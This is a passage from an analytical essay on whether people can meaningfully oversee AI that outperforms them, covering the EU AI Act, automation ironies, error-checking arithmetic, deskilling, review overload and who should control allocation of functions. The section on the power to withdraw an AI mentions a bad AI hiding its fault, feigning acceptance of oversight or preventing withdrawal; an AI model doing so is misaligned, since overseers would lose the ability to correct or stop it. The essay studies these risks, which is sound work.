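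Understanding, awareness and interpretation in Article 14 concern the overseer's ability, while overriding and stopping the system concern authority. Article 14 therefore covers much of what the ordering requires. It doesn't establish who is to blame when an overseer fails, and an overseer could have every power it lists without anyone having both parts of the understanding that tracing requires.

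This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Protecting health and safety is a performance reason, which would lapse if an AI were safer than its overseer in every situation. The warning about automation bias would also matter much less, since always following the AI would give the best results. Fundamental rights may provide a lasting reason for oversight, if people have a right to have a human consider their case.

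An AI that runs air traffic control would be hard to stop safely, because aircraft can't stay in the air until somebody repairs it. Human controllers, or a simpler machine, would have to land every aircraft already flying. Article 14 of the AI Act might not apply to such a system directly, because the Act leaves high-risk AI in certain regulated products largely to those sectors' own legislation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

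As of October 2026, the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, don't yet apply. They were originally due under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before that deadline. The new dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets them out, are:

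| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that come under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's text shows no amendment to Article 14, so it appears that providers have the same obligations under it but more time to comply.

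The extra time may help, because providers still have to work out what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight works, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Without them, a company could give its supervisor a training course and a stop button and claim to comply, even though she still had only 12 seconds for each instruction.

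## Whether people can oversee a more capable system

Even with two minutes for each instruction, the supervisor could improve on the AI only if she could tell its good turns from its bad ones. An AI that directs aircraft better than she does will sometimes choose a turn she would never have chosen, and she then has to work out whether that turn is a good one or a mistake.

Human factors researchers worried about whether people could oversee more capable machines before any existed. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues warned of boredom and lost skill, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could take over when a complex automatic machine broke down. They pointed out that an air traffic controller can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless he already understood the traffic when it began. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for example by preventing a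 controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automating an industrial plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, but they leave the operators the hardest part of the job, the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These often include taking control of the plant when the automatic system fails.

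An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again, and he takes over when something is already wrong, without an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but somebody answering an alarm can't do that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

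Experiments show that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for longer than about half an hour. Managers can make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used to detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions matters most for a superintelligent system. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer is faster and considers more factors, so the operator can't follow it step by step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If he disagrees, it is unclear why anyone should believe him, since human judgement wasn't good enough to make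 the decision.

Losing the skill to take over from a machine matters less if the machine hardly ever fails. But checking its decisions gets harder as it improves, because its mistakes become rarer and probably harder to spot.

### When a human check lowers the error rate

"Impossible" is too strong, though, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI writes prescriptions and a pharmacist reviews each one. Whether she reduces the number of errors depends on three quantities:

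- *e*, the share of prescriptions that the AI gets wrong;
- *d*, the share of those errors that she catches and corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct prescriptions that she wrongly changes.

After her review, the errors she missed are still there, and she has added some of her own:

error rate after checking = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

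Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of prescriptions wrong, and the pharmacist catches half of its errors but wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct prescriptions. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, 100 are wrong and she corrects 50 of them, but she introduces errors into 198 of the 9,900 that were right. Patients end up with 248 wrong prescriptions, so her checking raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 2.48 per cent.

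She isn't careless, since she leaves 98 per cent of the correct prescriptions alone. But there are 99 correct prescriptions for every wrong one, so even a small tendency to interfere does a lot of damage. The better the AI gets, the less she can afford to interfere. If she still catches half of its errors, the limits are:

| AI's error rate | Correct prescriptions she can wrongly change before checking adds errors |
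|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 18 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,998 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 in 19,998 |

A pharmacist can reduce an AI's prescribing errors without being better at prescribing than the AI. If the AI got 1 per cent of prescriptions wrong, and she caught only 5 per cent of those errors and never changed a correct prescription, the error rate would fall to 0.95 per cent. People can therefore usefully check a machine that outperforms them, as long as most of their interventions are right.

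The formula assumes that whenever she changes a wrong prescription, her replacement is right. That is safe for a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant. With hundreds of drugs to choose from, she may replace one wrong drug with another. If her corrections are right only 60 per cent of the time, she removes 30 errors instead of 50. The formula also counts every change to a correct prescription as a new error, which overstates her errors if two drugs would work equally well. And it leaves out the time that checking takes away from her patients.

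The values of *d* and *f* can also change. If the pharmacist comes to trust the AI, she will probably change fewer correct prescriptions and catch fewer errors. Telling her to be more suspicious may lead her to do more of both. To improve the result reliably, she needs better information about which prescriptions are wrong.

The AI itself can provide such information if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose it marks 500 of the 10,000 prescriptions as doubtful, and 50 of those are wrong. If she reviews only these, with the same skill as before, she corrects 25 errors and spoils 9 correct prescriptions. The total falls from 100 errors to 84. She does less work and gets a better result, though she never sees the 50 errors that the AI did not mark.

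### When a check that adds errors is still worth having

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose 99 of the AI's 100 errors would each cause a patient one day of discomfort, and the other would kill someone. Suppose also that each correct prescription the pharmacist wrongly changes causes one day of discomfort, and that a death counts as 1,000 such days, which is surely too few.

The expected harm is 1,099 days without her and 747.5 days with her. With her, the harm consists of 49.5 days from the minor errors she misses, 500 from the even chance that she misses the fatal one, and 198 from the prescriptions she spoils. The hospital should keep her, even though she makes its error rate two and a half times as high.

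In general, if *H* is the average harm that she prevents by correcting an error and *h* is the average harm of a wrong change, checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *h*.

With the pharmacist's figures, *H* must be about four times *h*. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person who lowers the average quality of a system's decisions, but it depends on two things that people easily take for granted.

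She has to catch fatal errors as well as minor ones. A tenfold overdose may be easier to spot than a slightly unsuitable antibiotic, which would strengthen the case for having her check. But if she caught only one in ten of the fatal errors, she would prevent about 150 days of harm and cause 198. Fatal errors are also rare, so there may be too few cases to measure how many she catches.

Her own interventions also have to be fairly safe. If even 1 in 396 of her wrong changes killed a patient, she would cause as many deaths as she prevented. This gives hospitals a reason to let her hold a prescription and ask for a second opinion instead of replacing it herself. A needless hold might cause an hour's delay, so she could act on weaker suspicions. An air traffic supervisor's interventions are much more dangerous than the pharmacist's because she usually can't put an aircraft on hold while she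 thinks.

All these figures also depend on somebody knowing the AI's error rate. When nobody does, reviewing the AI's work has the further use of helping people estimate it. A hospital could do this by having someone review a random sample of prescriptions, without letting the reviewer change any of them.

### Experts working with a better machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such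 as writing.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about working with the far more capable systems of 2026. Many also used simple tasks and volunteers with no special training. Experts might do better because they are more likely to recognise a mistake.

Two randomised trials with doctors had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it had access to better answers but mostly failed to benefit from them.

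In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, many of the same researchers asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no sign that adding a doctor improved on GPT-4's answers.

Doctors did not have to approve or reject a finished answer in either trial, so the results don't show how many errors they would have caught or how many correct answers they would have rejected. A hospital would need both figures to decide whether to keep a human check. GPT-4 is also old by now, and doctors would have less to add to a better model's answers unless its explanations were good enough for them to see where it was wrong.

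People may also misjudge their own performance when they use AI. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites two studies with 698 participants in which AI help made people more accurate at logical reasoning, but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer has to know when her own judgement is good enough to act on.

### Skill that fades

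The pharmacist's ability to catch errors may not last either. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

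The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and only a few months had passed. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed when the AI was introduced. The study needs repeating before anyone treats a loss of that size as typical.

Experiments on learning provide similar evidence. Trifonov and Levit describe a field experiment in which unrestricted AI improved students' mathematics while they had it but left them doing worse without it in the short term. A tutor designed with teachers' advice, which limited the help it gave, mostly avoided this loss. In another experiment, programmers who learned an unfamiliar code library with AI help later understood it less well on average and were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to check an AI's programming.

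The programmers and students had failed to acquire a skill, not lost one they already had, and that may be the bigger problem in the long run. An experienced doctor can perhaps recover her skill with practice, but a doctor who trained with the AI from the start has no earlier skill to recover. The number of people able to check the AI would then fall as the older doctors retired, even if none of them got worse.

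### More work than anyone can review

In software companies, AI can already produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The company reached the goal ten months later, when it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

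Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them had risen only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| An automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |
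| A human review with a written comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. So people mostly approved the extra work rather than carefully reviewing more of it.

Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of mistakes, didn't rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had never caught much. The damage may also not have shown up yet. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, which is reassuring, but they couldn't rule out a gradual decline. They warn that counting reversals misses many defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

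The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its developers could spend on it, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere, but it isn't unique to this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although reviewers would normally want to look harder at newcomers' work.

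The same thing is happening at AI companies building their own systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. If they are right, oversight could fail even without a superintelligence.

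### Checking what is easy to check

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but finding those two factors by hand takes longer. Where checking is much easier, Bainbridge's objection is much weaker, because the operator only needs to recognise a right answer and doesn't need to be as good as the computer. Then *d* can be close to 100 per cent and *f* close to zero.

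In air traffic control, planning turns for forty aircraft is hard, but a simple program can check whether the plan keeps every pair far enough apart. People can understand and test such a program completely, which they could never do with the AI that made the plan. Fitts and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, with a human controller in the AI's place.

But the program checks only what somebody thought to put in it. A plan could keep all the aircraft apart and still send them all over the same hospital at night. Many of the decisions people would most like to check have no quick test. If an AI recommends a new way of teaching children to read, people may need ten years to find out whether it made the children better readers, and longer to find out whether it made them hate books.

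Designers can sometimes make a system's decisions easier to check, but the system may then perform worse. Bainbridge observed that if a person has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if better methods exist. A superintelligent air traffic controller that used only manoeuvres its supervisor understood might cause more delay, and perhaps more collisions, than one without that restriction. The restriction would improve safety only if the supervisor caught enough additional errors to outweigh any extra collisions.

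### Using AI to review AI

AI can help people check work when there is too much for them to check alone. One AI might, for instance, point out the weak steps in another's argument so that a person could concentrate on those. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

As with the radiologist and the AI reading scans, a second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If the AI that reviews prescriptions was trained similarly to the AI that writes them, both may miss the same errors, and the reviewer will then approve them. False alarms also add up, so two reviewers who can each change a prescription may wrongly change more correct ones than either would alone.

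Somebody also has to judge the AI reviewer. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here, and adding a third AI to watch the second raises the same question about the third. People can partly address this by testing the reviewer on cases where they already know the right answer. These tests work well for the kinds of error people know about, but they give less assurance about cases beyond human understanding, where people would need it most.

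Bodkin and colleagues say that the research has made progress in limited settings but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods to oversee its systems in production. Automated code review of the kind He and colleagues studied is common, but it often replaces human judgement instead of strengthening it. An AI reviewer could extend people's oversight by giving them a short list of doubtful decisions, but if it simply approved 84 per cent of the work, they would know less about the work than before.

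### Practice reserved for people

People could also keep some work so that they stay able to judge the rest. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on simulators if managers wouldn't accept that. Trifonov and Levit generalise this idea as "developmental function allocation". They count the abilities people keep or acquire as one of the results of an allocation, alongside how well people and machines perform today. A designer should ask which human ability is at stake, who or what does the important reasoning, and what the person could do if the AI were unavailable.

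Their main interest is education. For example, a student who wants to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational might tell the AI to withhold the decisive step and ask her questions until she finds it. The AI would then test whether she could adapt the proof to the square root of 3. By the same principle, an AI could type up a doctor's notes, since nobody needs to practise typing them, but it would have her reach her own diagnosis before showing her its own.

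Trifonov and Levit's position paper makes predictions to test, so they have no results of their own yet. They also accept that withholding help can backfire when a beginner lacks the basics, and that safety or lack of time should sometimes come first. A patient with a suspected stroke shouldn't wait while a junior doctor works out the diagnosis for herself. Patients may get worse care so that a doctor can learn, as they may when surgeons operate to stay in practice.

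Practice also prepares people mainly for the situations they have practised. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators have to learn general strategies for solving problems. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. But a company has little incentive to spend more on training operators when it needs them less often.

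Even perfect practice can't take people beyond human ability. That ability is enough to run a simpler system if the AI stops, and probably enough to catch crude errors, but it won't let a doctor see why an AI chose a treatment that no human doctor would have thought of. Reserved practice therefore prepares people better for taking over than for checking a superintelligence.

Comprehension audits would at least reveal when people had stopped understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick an important piece of an AI company's research and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they can explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

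Someone who knows nothing can sign an approval form but would struggle to pass such an audit. But nobody has tried one at a leading AI company. The audit also wouldn't require people to explain the internal causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands those well enough. It would slow research to the pace at which people can understand it, as the proposal intends, but this would put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors refused to be audited.

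### Removing a supervisor who can't supervise

If a person can't usefully check a system's work, it may be better not to pretend that she does. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, defend what they call the "cliff-edge" principle. Designers should keep a person in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then hand the task over completely. They think most of the trouble comes from the levels in between, where the machine does nearly everything and a person waits to take over if it fails. They make an exception for small parts of a task that need little conscious thought, such as traction control, which stops a car's wheels from spinning.

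One objection is that people will die while designers wait. Young and Stanton cite models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that designers can use the same sensors to help drivers, for instance by warning them when they are too close to the car in front. This is a good reply if warnings save about as many lives as automation would. If warnings save far fewer, the people who die have the same complaint as patients whose hospital keeps its worse surgeons, which is that a safer option was available.

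Whether to remove a human supervisor depends on whether the system's errors do less harm with her or without her. Perfect reliability is the wrong standard, because no machine will ever meet it and people don't either. If an AI made one fatal error in every million decisions, a supervisor who caught none of those errors and added two per million of her own would make the system worse.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives a reason to be careful about removing people. It argues that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions that designers failed to imagine, although engineers tend to see human variability as a source of error. In one hospital study, anaesthetists had to work out their own elaborate set-up routine before each operation because the new monitoring screens didn't show what they needed. If the hospital had judged the screens by how well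 the operations went, it might have concluded that the technology worked and the improvising was unnecessary.

In the hypothetical, an AI would adapt better than the anaesthetists, so this reason would no longer apply, though it still matters for any real system. But having people present isn't enough by itself. Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the nose down. The pilots were highly trained, but they had little chance of correcting the software because nobody had told them it existed.

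Supervision can be nominal because nobody could do the job, or because the employer has made it impossible. A company shouldn't be able to give its air traffic supervisor 12 seconds to check each instruction and then cite her poor record as grounds for removing her. It could test her more fairly by giving her past cases with known outcomes, two minutes for each and good displays, then counting the errors she caught and the sound instructions she changed. If she passed, the company would need ten supervisors to cover 300 instructions an hour, and could decide whether catching those errors justified paying ten salaries.

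If the air traffic controller failed even then, passengers would be safer if she stopped approving individual turns. She could instead investigate noise complaints, audit a sample of the AI's decisions and spend part of each week directing simulated traffic by hand. With that practice, somebody would still know how to guide aircraft to land if people decided to take the job back from the AI.

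## Who decides the allocation and whether it can be reversed

Taking air traffic control back from the AI would itself be an allocation, so somebody would need the power to make it. Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes how to divide functions between people and machines, who divides them, and who can authorise the division. The "allocation agent" that divides them may be a person or an AI, and may need approval from another person or AI.

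Abbass describes software that would continuously reallocate functions between people and machines. It would move some of a machine's functions to a person if the machine were hacked, and some of a person's functions to a machine if it detected a possible impostor in that person's place. He thinks that who should authorise such a change depends on how much time there is, who has the skill to judge, and how bad a mistake would be. An autopilot that detects a storm five minutes ahead can hand the aircraft to the pilot, but five seconds isn't enough time for her to take over.

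An AI that could do everything would be faster and more skilled at this as well, which suggests a simple argument:

1. Deciding who performs which function is itself a function.
2. The AI performs every function better than any person.
3. Each function should go to the better performer.
4. So the AI should decide who performs which function.

This conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because a wise AI might leave people plenty to do. It might let a village run its own library, for instance, but the villagers would run it only for as long as the AI thought they should.

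The AI has no authority to allocate functions until somebody gives it that authority, so people have to make at least one allocation themselves, but this doesn't show that they should make any others.

### Why knowing best may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund argues that people do not gain authority over others just by knowing better what to do. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy," while granting that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006).

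Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since being outnumbered doesn't make anyone wrong, but Estlund's case doesn't rest on numbers. Estlund holds that people in authority must be able to justify their authority to those they rule, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Some objections, such as a man's complaint that the arrangement doesn't make him king, don't count, but others do even if they turn out to be mistaken.

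In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund examines John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps people rule wisely, but educated people may also share some trait that makes them rule worse, and the harm may cancel the benefit. A government could correct for race, class and gender by giving the extra votes to a representative sample of the educated, but not for a bias that nobody had noticed. Estlund thinks it is reasonable to object that there might be such a bias.

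This objection applies fairly well to an AI. The training that made it very good at directing aircraft might also have given it a slight preference for large airlines, which nobody thought to test for. But human voters may have unnoticed biases too, and Estlund says his argument can't establish that everyone should have an equal vote. The objection can therefore defeat an AI's claim to authority without showing that people have a better one. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) also disputes that the objection rules out every form of government by those who know best.

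In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan defends nearly the opposite view. He argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, and that giving everyone a vote violates it. But "competent" more naturally means "good enough" than "as good as the best available", so this right doesn't by itself require putting the AI in charge. A patient has a right to a competent surgeon, but not usually to the best surgeon in the country. Human voters could be good enough even if an AI would govern better, although it would be hard to call them that if their choices led to thousands of deaths that the AI would have prevented.

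### Being superior and being known to be superior

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, explains that the purpose of obeying an expert is to make up for one's own ignorance. If a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't reach him tells someone else what to do, that person should obey, because she has a duty to help and will do so better by following the doctor than her own judgement. But the doctor's authority makes up for her ignorance only if she can recognise a doctor more reliably than she can treat a heart attack.

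Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a town council makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time. It could hand its decisions to an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, but there is also an equally persuasive AI that is right only half the time. If the council has a chance *q* of picking the better one, its decisions will be right this often:

0.95*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)

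That exceeds 80 per cent only if *q* is more than two-thirds. Even if the better AI never made a mistake, *q* would have to be more than 60 per cent, so improving that AI hardly helps a council that can't tell which AI is better.

People can recognise an expert more easily on some questions than on others. As Viehoff points out, people who can't make shoes can still tell whether a shoe fits. But they can judge an expert's record on moral questions only by their own moral views, so people who disagree will choose different experts. No single expert will then have the authority over everyone that a government needs. In air traffic control, the public might agree that an AI had prevented collisions, but would find it much harder to agree that it had struck the right balance between delays and noise.

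Viehoff considers whether people could obey an authority without knowing what justifies it, as a small child obeys a parent. That could get everyone to follow the same AI, but he thinks this policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. It would work well if the AI happened to be good, but the people following it couldn't tell whether it was.

Suppose, though, that everybody knew the AI pursued the right ends and was better than people at achieving them. No reasonable person could then suspect it of hidden bias, and everyone would agree on who the expert was. Estlund reports that even Aristotle, who thought a group usually judges better than its wisest member, believed that someone so wise that consulting others would gain nothing ought to rule. Most of Estlund's and Viehoff's objections to rule by experts therefore seem to apply only while people don't know these things about the AI.

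### Whether an AI could find out what people want and do it

Another reason people should make the allocation is that it determines how they will live. The villagers who would run the library or lose it have a stake in the decision that the AI lacks. What they want to keep also seems to be up to them. If they prefer a badly run library of their own to a perfect one run by the AI, it is hard to see what mistake the AI could correct.

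But the AI could find out what people want and arrange things accordingly, without overruling them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might learn people's preferences so well that it could predict how those preferences would change, so people wouldn't have to keep stating them. Political participation might still be valuable in itself, or people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to take part when they only made the results worse.

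This is the best reply in favor of letting the AI decide, because it appeals to people's own wishes. It works fairly well for wishes that people already have. But the villagers may not yet know whether they want to run the library. They might change their minds after hearing at a meeting that the widow who opens it on Thursdays would miss the company. An AI could perhaps predict that too, but its prediction wouldn't count as their decision, just as predicting that a patient would consent doesn't count as consent.

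An AI that influenced people's wishes could make those wishes easier to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Consent would then not be enough to make a deal acceptable. They suggest that it might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the deal. Either safeguard could help, but people would need to know that the adviser or guardian had the right goals, which they didn't know about the first AI.

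Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) examines a milder form of rule by AI, in which algorithms structure or make government decisions. He worries partly that such systems collect information about people secretly, but mostly that people can't follow how they reach their decisions. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in and understand them, and that an algocracy might fail this test even if it produced better results. He doubts that remedies such as human review or technology that improves people's minds would be enough.

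Most citizens don't understand how a central bank sets interest rates, but some economists outside the bank do. They can explain its mistakes to everybody else, and a legislature can change the bank's instructions or replace its governors. If no human could follow the AI's reasons, citizens would have to rely mainly on the power to remove whoever decides.

That power also matters for choosing between four kinds of control over an AI, a choice that *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) presents as unavoidable. In its example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over somewhere safe. Under aligned control, it infers that she needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an instruction and takes her to a gym because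 it predicts that a workout would do her good.

Yampolskiy argues that people can't be both safe and in control. If the AI obeys them, they may give it foolish or malicious orders. If it does what it knows is best, they become like babies, looked after by capable parents but not in charge. The conflict is real, but the choice is less stark than he suggests, because how much people who delegate control are like babies depends on whether they can take it back. A baby can't dismiss its parents, but a passenger who lets the car plan her whole day may still be able to take over the driving.

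### What the power to take a function back is worth

Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply for ten years. To be able to take the job back, the city must train engineers and maintain manual valves, which costs 1 unit a year, or 10 in all. A bad system would do 100 units of damage a year, and the fault would show after the first year.

A bad system does 1,000 units of damage if the city has no power to withdraw, but only 100 if it does, so the power saves 900. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the system is bad, the power saves 18 units on average (0.02 × 900), and the city should give up the 10 units needed to keep it. If the chance is 1 per cent, the power saves only 9 on average, and the city shouldn't. The break-even chance is about 1 in 90.

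In general, if *p* is the chance of a bad system, *L* the damage it does each year, *n* the number of years, *k* the number of years before the fault shows, and *c* the yearly cost of the power, keeping the power pays when

*p* × *L* × (*n* − *k*) > *c* × *n*.

With a 2 per cent chance of a bad system, the result depends heavily on how soon the fault shows:

| When the fault shows | Value of the power to withdraw | Cost of keeping it |
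|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 18 | 10 |
| After 3 years | 14 | 10 |
| After 5 years | 10 | 10 |
| After 8 years | 4 | 10 |
| Never | 0 | 10 |

If the fault stays hidden, the city has paid for a power to withdraw that nobody knows when to use. It would do better to spend money on finding faults. An inspection that revealed a hidden fault after one year would be worth up to 8 units over the decade, because it would make the power to withdraw worth 18 at a cost of 10. The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If it had a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault each year, the power would be worth about 11, just enough to justify its cost. At 1 in 10, the power would be worth only about 7. People's limited ability to review an AI's work would lower these chances.

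The sum leaves out some things that could change the answer:

- **Withdrawal may fail.** A bad superintelligence might prevent it, or the engineers might have forgotten how to run the pumps. Withdrawal has to have at least a 56 per cent chance of working to be worth 10 units.
- **The city may withdraw a good system.** Suppose a good system saves 20 units a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the city wrongly abandons it for good after the first year. That costs 8.8 units on average, which reduces the value of the power from 18 to 9.2.
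- **The worst damage may come in the first year.** If the system poisons the city in its first month, withdrawing it afterwards doesn't help the dead. Only testing before the handover could have saved them.
- **The damage may be far greater.** If a bad system would do 10,000 units of damage a year, the power is worth keeping even when the chance of a bad system is only 1 in 9,000.

A good AI that knew it was good would see the city's 10 units as wasted. The city would still be right to spend them because, unlike the AI, it has a 2 per cent doubt about whether the AI is good. The two could have the same values and disagree only because they have different evidence. A good AI that understood the city's position should accept the arrangement. But a bad AI might accept it too, if it expected to hide its fault or prevent the withdrawal, so an AI's agreement wouldn't be much reassurance.

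These reasons for keeping the power depend on the AI's performance, and would lapse if people came to know that the AI had no fault. A more lasting reason is that the power keeps people from depending on the AI's goodwill. People change their aims, as in Francois's example of the society that comes to care about other mammals, and people born later never agreed to the arrangement. A well-aimed AI would presumably adapt to their wishes, but if they couldn't dismiss it, they would have a say only because it chose to listen. The value of this independence is hard to measure, but it would make the power worth something even to people who were certain that the AI would never fail them.

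### How functions pass to machines with nobody deciding

Much of the allocation may happen without anyone deciding on it. Peter Hancock, who expects machines to push people out of most work, points out that the public never voted for mines without miners or farms without farmers. Companies pursued profit, which he thinks depends on what work costs and not on who or what does it.

Each of these decisions may be easy to reverse on its own. Suppose 100 hospitals employ surgeons, and one of them replaces its surgeons with an AI. If the AI disappoints, the hospital can hire surgeons from the other 99. Every hospital can reason this way, and each is right as long as the others don't act on it. Once all 100 have replaced their surgeons, there are none left to hire and medical schools have stopped training them, so the change is permanent even though no hospital chose to make it so.

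In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen to a whole society. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. That need, along with votes and consumer choice, has helped keep both responsive to people. If AI takes over the work, the need weakens. The losses may also reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over the future, even if no AI rebels and nobody wants that result.

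The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if AI systems reliably did what their designers intended, at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AIs whether they were losing influence and how to keep it. This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose power without noticing, but a warning that human surgery is dying out is less help to a single hospital. If one hospital in 100 keeps its surgeons and the others don't, it loses money and human surgery dies out anyway. The hospitals would need an agreement or a law that bound them all, though a capable AI might help them negotiate one.

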